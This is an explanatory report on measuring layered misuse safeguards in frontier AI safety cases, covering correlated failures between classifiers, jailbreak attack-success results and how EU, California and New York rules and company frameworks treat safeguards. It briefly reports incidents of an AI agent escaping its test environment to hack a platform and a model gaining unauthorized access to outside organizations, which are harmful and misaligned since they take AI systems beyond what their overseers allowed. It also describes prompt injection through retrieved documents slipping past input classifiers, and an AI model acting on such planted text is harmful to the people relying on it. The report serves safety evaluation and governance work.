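# Measuring each safeguard layer in defense-in-depth safety cases for frontier AI

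## Safety cases, layered safeguards and the multiplication argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms for decades. More recently the idea has spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their published safety policies. The argument for a powerful model is often that it could help somebody cause serious harm, but an attacker would first have to get past several safeguards, none of them perfect. Engineers call this use of several safeguards defense in depth. Each safeguard is a layer, and the layers of a deployed system, working together in a fixed order, form its stack.

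### The parts of a safety case

The standard definition of a safety case comes from the British military's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. In each industry, regulators had previously written detailed rules and checked that operators followed them. Safety cases shifted the burden of explanation to operators, who have to show how they have met a goal set by the regulator.

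*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and sketches each for an imaginary AI system.

- The **objective** fixes what "safe enough" means. In their sketch, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
- The **argument** is a tree of claims that, if all true, add up to the objective.
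- The **evidence** supports the claims at the bottom of the tree. It might include test results, expert consultations and a report from a red team, the people or programs that a developer engages to try to defeat its safeguards.
- The **scope** states the conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch anyone with a free online account can reach the model, an AI assistant flags suspected violations to staff, and the developer must write a new case once the model's abilities have grown past a stated margin.

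A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe. Good test results are not enough, because the developer must also explain why those results together imply that the system meets its safety objective. When safeguards are layered, this explanation is most of the work. For example, a company can publish an excellent figure for one classifier and a careful description of its account bans without showing how much protection the two give together.

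Safety cases are widely used, but it is less certain that they prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who favor them, concede that industries have adopted them because they look sensible, not because conclusive evidence supports them. They also warn that a safety case can decay into paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see a further weakness in safety cases for AI. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps. They argue that much of the work on frontier AI starts with a finished model and a claim that it is safe because tests found no problem. This criticism applies to some extent to layered safeguards, because several of the usual layers are added around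 a model that already has the dangerous ability.

### Why developers came to argue from safeguards

*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the other ways to argue that a model is safe into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not do so given the measures around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system behaves well even though it could do great harm. A deference argument relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers.

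Inability is by far the simplest of these arguments, because a model that cannot help with a weapon needs no safeguards against people who ask it to. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to start with this argument because developers already tested their models for dangerous abilities. They also expected the argument to stop holding as models improved.

It did not hold for long. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. By July 2026, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was treating all three models in a family, including the cheapest, as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. GPT-6 Astra followed two months later. It can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them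 across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and it is OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic likewise treats that model as having capabilities relevant to making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

Developers can still make inability arguments for some risks. Astra, for instance, scored below OpenAI's provisional thresholds on its current tests for the Critical level in biology. But when a model does have the dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on the other kinds of argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs explicit mitigations against misuse, and the safety case has to account for them. The results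 of safeguard tests, unlike those of inability tests, depend on the attacker as well as the model, and the developer can only estimate the attacker's skill, patience and budget.

### A typical stack

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that includes the UK AI Security Institute, describes the safeguards a hypothetical developer might use for a hosted AI assistant. A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, so every request passes through the developer's systems. The safeguards listed are close to those large companies use.

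| Layer | What it acts on | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's own behavior | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests |
| Input classifier | The user's request, before the model answers | A separate program screens every request, rejects harmful ones and logs them |
| Output classifier | The request and the model's answer, read together | A second program blocks harmful answers and logs them |
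| Account banning | One user's history of suspicious requests | The developer suspends, warns and finally bans the user, and may report the worst cases to the authorities |
| Identity checks | The person behind an account | A banned user has difficulty opening a new account |
| Bounties | Weaknesses that outsiders discover | The developer pays people who report a way around the safeguards |
| Patching | Weaknesses the developer has learned of | The developer adds the new attacks to its training data and updates the model and classifiers, every 24 hours in this example |

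The layers in this table work in different ways. Refusal training and the two classifiers each act on a single request and either stop it or let it through. Bans and identity checks act on people, over days or weeks. Bounties and patching make the next attack harder but do nothing about the one that has just succeeded. The fraction of harmful requests that a classifier lets through is easy to state, but it is much harder to say what the corresponding fraction would be for a bounty.

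Actual safeguard stacks have more layers. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra include refusals, automated monitors, offline detection after the event, and blocks and bans. The model can also become more cautious with users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. Another monitor checks the model's written reasoning and actions for signs that the model itself is doing something unauthorized. Limiting access is also a safeguard. Before the release, OpenAI announced that it would initially open advanced cybersecurity work only to a group of testers.

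The Astra card also reports results for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal training. OpenAI ran these tests with the production safeguards switched off and notes that the results measure one layer of the stack. They give information about refusal training but don't show how often an attacker would beat the deployed system. The same caution applies to most published figures of this type.

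### Slices, holes and products

The usual picture of defense in depth is the Swiss cheese model, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) takes from the safety researcher James Reason. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions under which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up, which, on this view, is very unlikely if there are enough slices.

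Suppose a red team sends 1,000 harmful requests to a system with two layers, an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier fails to stop 100 of them. A layer's **miss rate** is the share of harmful cases it fails to stop, so the input classifier's miss rate is 10%. The testers then switch off the input classifier and try the output classifier alone on the same requests. It fails to stop 200, so its miss rate is 20%.

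The **joint miss rate**, the share of harmful cases that every layer misses, is what matters when both layers are on. If the 100 requests that got past the first classifier are no harder for the second classifier than any others, it will miss about 20% of them, or 20 requests. The joint miss rate is then 2%, which is 10% times 20%. We can multiply the miss rates because this example assumes **independence**, meaning that a failure in one layer makes a failure in the other neither more nor less likely.

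Now suppose those 100 requests are in a language that neither classifier handles well, and the second classifier misses 60 of them. Its **conditional miss rate**, which is its miss rate on only the cases that the other layer has already missed, is then 60%. The joint miss rate triples to 6%, even though the layers' separate miss rates are still 10% and 20%. With those two rates, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%, and no amount of testing the classifiers one at a time would narrow the range.

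The **attack success rate** is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain a harmful result from the system. If 20 of the red team's requests pass both layers but five of the answers are useless, the attack success rate is 1.5%, a little below the joint miss rate. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. An attacker with a 1.5% chance per attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts. OpenAI's tests of Astra against attackers that adapt over a conversation account for repeated attempts by scoring the model against an attack budget. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all *n*.

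Dung and Mai show how much the multiplication seems to offer. They compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where harm follows only if all ten fail at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm with ten techniques is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, which is a hundred million times lower than with the single technique. This appeals to anyone writing a safety case because nobody knows how to build a single AI safeguard that fails once in ten billion times, but a safeguard that fails one time in ten is well within reach.

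Dung and Mai then keep the ten techniques and change one assumption. Let each technique fail exactly when the others do. The chance of harm is now 10%, the same as for any one of them alone, and ten times worse than the single good technique at the start. Nine of the ten have added nothing. (They go on to compare real alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that many ways of failing are common to several of them.)

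Real stacks presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and the territory between them is enormous. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots with seven layers, first multiplies bypass rates as if the layers were independent. It then corrects the result for layers that rely on a similar reading of a message's meaning, since an attack that evades one of them may evade the rest. The correction slides between the independent product and the rate of a single layer according to a correlation figure, ρ, that runs from 0 to 1:

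P(correlated) = P(independent)^(1−ρ) × P(worst layer)^ρ

For Dung and Mai's ten techniques, that formula gives a chance of harm of about three in a million when ρ is one half. That is still small, but it is about 30,000 times the figure under independence. The formula only interpolates, and it does not help determine ρ for a particular stack.

Besides ignoring correlation, the product can mislead by counting layers that could not have stopped the attack. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through an insurer's assistant with miss rates chosen for illustration. When a user openly tries to override the assistant's instructions, the model misses 40% of attempts, the input classifier 30% and the output filter 50%, so the product is 6%. When the hostile instruction is inside a document that the assistant retrieves, the input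 classifier hardly helps because it screens only the user's harmless message. The model alone lets 80% of these attacks through, and adding the classifier reduces that only to 76%. A request for a file that the user has no right to see passes all three layers every time, and only access control on the documents stops it. A stack therefore has a separate miss rate for each kind of attack. In the same illustration, the input classifier and output filter together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests, and each added filter tends to increase such false refusals.

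Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate whenever the layers fail independently. Their independence is a factual claim about a particular stack, and the developer has to support it like any other claim in a safety case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls independence "the resource that defence in depth spends." *SAGE* (2026) adds that a shared cause of failure sets a floor on the joint miss rate, so if one event could disable every layer in one case out of a thousand, no number of extra layers would justify claiming a rate below one in a thousand. Anyone reviewing a case that rests on stacked safeguards therefore needs to ask how well each layer stops the attacks it is meant for, and how often the layers fail together.

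## What laws, codes and company frameworks require developers to show

By December 2026, a frontier developer has to give several governments information about its safeguards. The European rules go furthest and call for evidence that the safeguards work, while the main American laws call mostly for a description of the developer's approach. None directly requires a developer to find out how often its safeguards fail together.

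The three most important texts are the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's frontier AI law, *SB 53* (2025), and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The full text of the EU chapter is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Anyone reviewing a safety case built on layers would want to know whether each law, code or company framework requires five things: evidence on individual safeguards, evidence on the whole set, evidence on how the safeguards depend on each other, outside testers, and a safety margin.

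| Question | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual safeguards | Yes, to the extent that the decision to release depends on them | No, only a description of how the developer applies safeguards | As in California, but "in detail" |
| The whole set | Yes, a justification that the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place | A description of how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate | As in California, but "in detail" |
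| Dependence between safeguards | No | No | No |
| Outside testers | Yes, with two exceptions | The developer describes its approach to using them and discloses how far they took part | As in California |
| Safety margin | Yes, but the developer chooses its size | No | No |

The third row matters most for layered safeguards. A developer could multiply the 10% and 20% miss rates of the two classifiers in the earlier example and report a joint miss rate of 2% without breaking any explicit rule about testing whether the rates can be multiplied. A regulator in Europe could still object that the developer had not justified its conclusion, but one in California or New York would have weaker grounds to do so.

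### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act obliges companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show compliance by following the Code, while others have to prove it some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list of signatories. The chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to only five to fifteen companies.

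When the Code came out in July 2025, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is still much more detailed than the American laws, but it lets developers set the most important numbers.

A developer first sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, normally as tiers, which are measurable levels defined by what a model can do. It then judges its model against them with a safety margin. Under the chapter, the margin must be "appropriate," with no set minimum, and must allow for several kinds of uncertainty, including the chance that somebody circumvents, deactivates or subverts the safeguards. The developer doesn't have to state the risk as a number. It may call a risk "moderate," and a reviewer then can't tell what joint miss rate the developer had in mind.

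Still, the margin is the natural place in the Code to deal with dependence. In the two-classifier example, a developer that has never tested for dependence could base its decision on the worst case of 10% instead of the 2% found by multiplying. The Code gives it a reason to do this but does not require it.

Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure," for example against jailbreaks or further training meant to remove them. The chapter's examples resemble a typical stack of input and output filters, training the model to refuse, and access limited to vetted users. The chapter does not set a number of layers or require them to work in different ways. Another of its examples is protection against a model's ability to subvert its other safeguards. This touches on the problem of a common cause, a single fact or event that makes several layers fail together, because a model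 with that ability might defeat several layers at once.

The most useful rule for measuring single layers is in the appendix on evaluation. The more the decision to release depends on "specific mitigations," the more broadly and deeply developers must test their safeguards. If a safety case relies heavily on an output classifier, the developer must therefore test that classifier thoroughly, including against people trying to beat it. When testing a safeguard, developers must consider whether it works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

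The rule leaves room for argument about what counts as specific. A developer might treat its two classifiers and its refusal training as one mitigation and publish a single figure for all three. That would be a legitimate end-to-end test, which covers the whole stack and records only whether the harmful result came out. But the figure would conceal a weak layer if another layer was strong, and a reviewer could reasonably reply that a safety case that cites each layer depends on each layer.

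The glossary also gives a long list of example ways to show that an evaluation is sound. One is to repeat the evaluation while varying parts of the setup, including the strength of the safeguards. Testers who switched off one layer at a time would learn a good deal about how the layers interact, but developers can demonstrate soundness in other ways.

All of this goes into a Model Report, which the developer normally gives the EU's AI Office by the time it releases the model. Much like a safety case, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also describe every safety mitigation and its limitations, and compare the risk with safeguards to the risk from the model at its full ability. This comparison shows the AI Office what the safeguards achieve together.

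The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are far too few to estimate one layer's miss rate, let alone how often several layers miss the same request. The AI Office can ask for more, and with enough samples it could check whether the same kinds of request keep getting past several layers. Developers need to publish only summaries for the public, and they may remove details that would weaken the safeguards if disclosed.

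The Code requires independent evaluators to take part unless the model is no riskier than one the developer has already shown to be acceptable, or the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, the developer has to count their absence as extra uncertainty. The evaluators cannot depend on the developer financially, and they should get adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. If they can test both that version and the fully safeguarded one, they can measure how much protection the whole stack adds. To measure each layer, they would need to turn layers on and off separately.

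Incident reports may eventually provide the most direct evidence about joint failure. After a serious incident, a signatory must submit a root cause analysis that includes any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. If a user obtained a harmful answer, every layer in its path missed it, and the analysis should help explain why. This evidence comes only after people have been harmed, and it will be scarce if incidents are rare.

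### Enforcement in Europe

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and order a company to reduce a risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarizes further rules that came into force on August 10, which cover how companies must give the Commission access to their models and how the Commission picks independent experts to help.

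Enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for those already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The EU has since postponed other parts of the Act, but the obligations for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. It also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under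 human direction’*). These topics all bear on layered safeguards, but none is specifically about dependence between layers.

Two incidents from the summer prompted some of the questions. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin writes that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient.

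The investigation has exposed a legal dispute about the Act's scope. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's powers. If they are right, the Act would apply to the safeguards around a released model but perhaps not to those that contain a model in the laboratory. The Code supports a broader reading, since its signatories agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. However, the Code is voluntary and is meant to explain the Act, so it cannot by itself extend the Act's scope.

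### California and New York

SB 53 mainly affects companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

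The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, three of which concern the strength of its safeguards: how it applies mitigations, how it reviews whether they are adequate before deploying a model, and how it uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

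A developer could therefore comply by writing that it relies on defense in depth and reviews the layers together before each release, without publishing a miss rate for any layer. When it releases a new model, it must also summarize its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the text seems to allow it to report that none did.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could matter when a developer calculates an overall miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of its layers, which assumes that the layers fail independently. If a developer announces that its layers are independent when its own test records show that the same attacks defeat most of them, the statement might well be misleading. The position is less clear if the developer never checked, because the law exempts statements made in good faith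 that were reasonable in the circumstances. A court might one day have to decide, with the help of experts, whether it is reasonable to assume independence without testing it.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 addressed this by aligning the act closely with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. They may make it clearer which documents companies must publish, but the act is no more specific about how good a safeguard must be. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version also omits the third-party audit requirement found in earlier drafts.

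The amended act covers the same ten matters but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework.

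New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which may be the most important difference in the long run. From 2028, an office in the department will also publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the act. New York could therefore ask for evidence about individual layers, or about their joint failure, without writing an entirely new law.

### Proposals in Congress

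Three bills before the US Congress, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would go further than the state laws. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system. A developer would need approval before it released an advanced model.
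- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, in the revised form put forward by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

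An earlier FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with Trahan as a cosponsor, included independent audits and was meant to set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The effect of these proposals on a stack of safeguards would depend greatly on the evaluations the new regulator designed. A licensing body could refuse to approve a model until the developer had shown how its layers fail together, or it could accept a list of layers. Evaluators inside a company would be well placed to switch layers on and off, if they had permission.

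The executive branch has moved sooner on outside scrutiny. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. The deadline alone does not fill the gap on dependence, because an auditor's usefulness is limited by the questions it has to answer.

### British guidance

The UK has no comparable law, but its AI Security Institute has published a method that fits layered safeguards better than most of the legislation does. *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) is voluntary guidance with five steps.

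1. State what the safeguards have to achieve: which harms they should prevent, and which attackers they should withstand.
2. Set out a plan that describes the safeguards and how they will meet those requirements.
3. Collect and document evidence on whether the safeguards are sufficient.
4. Plan how to reassess the safeguards after release, when new attacks will appear.
5. Justify why the evidence and the plan for reassessment, taken together, are enough.

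The British method requires a developer to define what is good enough before it measures its safeguards. This order helps because a developer that measures its classifier first may then look for a reason to call the result good enough. If the requirement is that a novice with a month to spend on it should not obtain a working protocol for a weapon, a classifier's miss rate on a standard set of prompts is only a small part of the evidence.

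The guidance also defines safeguards broadly. Besides those that act on the model's inputs and outputs, it covers those that control access, such as identity checks and account bans, and those that keep the other safeguards working, such as bounties and quick repairs, so one argument covers the whole stack. Independence would come up in the last step, where a developer that multiplies the layers' miss rates has to justify doing so. But the five steps do not prescribe a test for independence.

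### What company frameworks promise

California and New York require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so breaking a promise in one can violate state law. The leading companies' frameworks treat safeguard layers quite differently.

Anthropic has been the most explicit about layered safeguards. For models that called for its third level of protection, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2025) required defense in depth, with a series of layers each designed to catch attempts that had slipped past the earlier ones. This nearly describes the conditional miss rate, but the policy did not require Anthropic to measure it. Instead, Anthropic promised to test the system as a whole, using red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently.

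In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic put more weight on regular Risk Reports. These explain how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the active safeguards fit together, and assess the overall risk. These reports are a good place to discuss joint failure, if Anthropic chooses to.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on an internal document called a Safeguards Report. The report must match each route to severe harm with the safeguards that block it, describe how well they work and assess the remaining risk. Matching safeguards to routes helps avoid counting a layer that could not have stopped the attack in question. The framework's examples of evidence include red-team results and the number of jailbreaks found in monitoring. OpenAI also promises to have third parties stress-test its safeguards, but only if it judges that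 a deployment warrants this and good outside testing is available.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, centers on safety cases. When a model becomes capable enough to make serious misuse possible, the company develops safeguards, tests their robustness and writes a safety case arguing that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level. An internal governance body reviews the case before general release. The framework puts less emphasis on a sequence of layers than Anthropic's version 2.2 did, and the quality of the evidence would vary by case.

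In these versions, no company commits to measuring how often layers fail together, and each largely keeps the final judgment about what is sufficient.

A broader comparison suggests that the three are typical in this respect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor has already promised to do.

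One criterion in an assessment of twelve companies requires proof that the measures protecting a deployed model are sufficient. One company scored 10% on it because it had cited its layers of safeguards without showing that they would be enough. This is a general difficulty with defense in depth as an argument. A list of layers can sound reassuring at any length, but readers can't tell a strong list from a weak one unless the company says what the layers must achieve together.

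Stelling and colleagues recommend that a framework pair each risk threshold with a control threshold. If a model reaches a certain level of danger, its safeguards must reach a certain measured level of effectiveness, and the company should explain why that level keeps the remaining risk within a stated limit. If the safeguards fall short, the company should pause. For a layered system, the control threshold would naturally apply to the joint miss rate. The companies are far from doing this, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

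The scores have weaknesses. They measure what a company has committed to in writing, which may be more or less than what it does, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. The assessors work for SaferAI or did during the study, and their benchmark follows an earlier proposal by Campos, a coauthor of the study, and others. A company that disagreed with the benchmark could score badly while managing its risks well. But the finding about vague language does not depend much on the exact scores. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its commitments. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

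### How specific the rules should be

Lawmakers have good reasons to avoid detailed rules about safeguards. Methods change fast, and a list written into law in 2023 would probably have left out the monitors that OpenAI now uses to read a model's written reasoning. The EU Code says that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge" and that developers who achieve equal or better safety by other means deserve recognition for it. Another analysis by the California State Assembly quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, which says that measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

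Unlike a fixed list of tests, flexible rules can also become stricter without an amendment. The Code often requires the "state of the art," which it defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what most companies already do. If researchers established a good way to measure how often layers fail together, a developer that kept multiplying untested miss rates would find it harder to claim that its evaluations met that standard.

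When a regulator enforces the standard, vague wording favors the company that wrote the safety case, because the company knows which tests it ran and which it skipped. A regulator that suspects that two classifiers share a weakness must first learn that both exist, then obtain the data, and then argue that an "appropriate" evaluation would have looked for the weakness. Under a purely descriptive law, it may never get past the first step. Frontier developers also largely set their own safety goals at present, whereas regulators set them in the older industries.

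A regulator could address independence between safeguard layers without detailed rules prescribing particular safeguards or tests. It could require any developer whose argument relies on several layers to state what it assumes about their joint failure and give its evidence, or else claim no more protection than its best single layer provides. Rules for nuclear plants and the process industries already deal with shared failures. The EU may not need new rules for this, since the AI Office could ask developers for these assumptions and evidence in its next request for information.

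## Measuring one layer on its own

Before a developer can find out how often its safeguards fail together, it needs a sound estimate of how often each one fails on its own. A figure such as "the classifier misses 10% of harmful requests" depends on which requests the testers sent, how hard they tried and where the developer set the blocking threshold, as well as on the classifier itself. Changing any of these test conditions can make the same layer look several times better or worse.

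### What to settle before testing

Testing starts with a threat model, which describes who the attackers are, what they want and what they can do. The British guidance also puts this step before any measurement. The threat model determines which harmful cases belong in the test. If a classifier is meant to keep a novice from getting help with a pathogen, the test should include requests a novice might make on that subject. The classifier's score on requests for phishing emails is little evidence of how well it does that job.

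The developer also has to define a miss, since a harmful request can get past a classifier without producing a harmful answer. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a defense for two small open models. In the first design, a classifier decided which requests needed extra protection. It cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, a miss rate of 39%. Judging from the paper's overall success rates, at most about half of those 116 led to a harmful answer. But the 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on that design, and the researchers removed the classifier.

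Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold score at which the system blocks a request. A stricter threshold reduces misses and increases false refusals. Testers should set the threshold before they see any results, because someone who can adjust it afterwards can get almost any miss rate they like.

Finally, testers must decide what the adversary knows and how many attempts it gets. Bayoumi and colleagues measured how much the number of attempts matters. They ran each defense once against 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They then had a second language model act as the attacker, writing its own requests and revising them up to ten times. It could read the replies but was not told which defense it faced. The table gives the share of the 300 harmful goals that the attacker achieved.

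| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, one attempt | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, one attempt | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| User's text marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered: both of these plus a check on the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

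On Llama, the reminder and the marking look equally good after one attempt, but after ten the marking fails about twice as often. A developer who relied on the single-attempt figures could easily pick the weaker layer. Seeing the replies helped the attacker less than having more attempts. In a sample of 100 goals on Qwen, the attacker beat the layered defense on 48 when it could see the replies and on 41 when it could not, a gap that may be due to chance. These models are far smaller than frontier systems, so the percentages won't apply to those systems, but a frontier developer has the same reason to state the attack budget next to every miss rate.

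### Three measurements that look alike

Suppose testers send the same 1,000 harmful requests to two classifiers, A and B, and record what each one does with every request.

| | B stops it | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stops it | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| A misses it | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Tested alone, B misses 100 of 1,000 requests, a miss rate of 10%. Tested only on the 100 requests that A missed, B misses 50, a conditional miss rate of 50%. If the developer removes B from the stack, the number of requests that get through rises from 50 to 100.

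The 10% figure is B's miss rate when it is the only safeguard. The joint miss rate depends on B's conditional miss rate, which is 50%. Multiplying 10% by 50% gives a joint miss rate of 5%, or 50 requests, which is five times the 1% you would get by multiplying the two separate miss rates.

Removing B shows how much it adds to the stack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives this gain as A's miss rate times one minus B's conditional miss rate, which is 5% of requests in the example. B stops 900 requests when tested alone, but A would have stopped 850 of those anyway. This calculation assumes that attackers keep sending the same requests after B is removed. Real attackers facing only A would look for requests that get past A, so the number of leaks could rise above 100.

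The three measurements can differ even more in practice. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers that decide whether somebody has permission for an action, such as opening a file. They used 1,215 requests based on public examples of access rules, 448 forbidden and 767 lawful. Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model, wrongly approved 261 of the forbidden requests, or 58%. Safeguard, an OpenAI model made for applying written policies, wrongly approved 12, or 2.7%. When both models had to approve a request, 11 forbidden requests still got through.

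Qwen3.5-9B therefore caught only one of the 12 requests that Safeguard missed, a conditional miss rate of 92%. Removing Qwen3.5-9B from the pair would let through one more forbidden request, while removing Safeguard would let through 250 more. Qwen3.5-9B stops 42% of forbidden requests on its own, so a safety case could accurately cite that figure even though the model adds almost nothing to this pair.

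That 92% is based on only 12 cases, and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to almost 100%. This is a general problem with conditional miss rates, because the better the first layer is, the fewer misses it leaves for testing the second.

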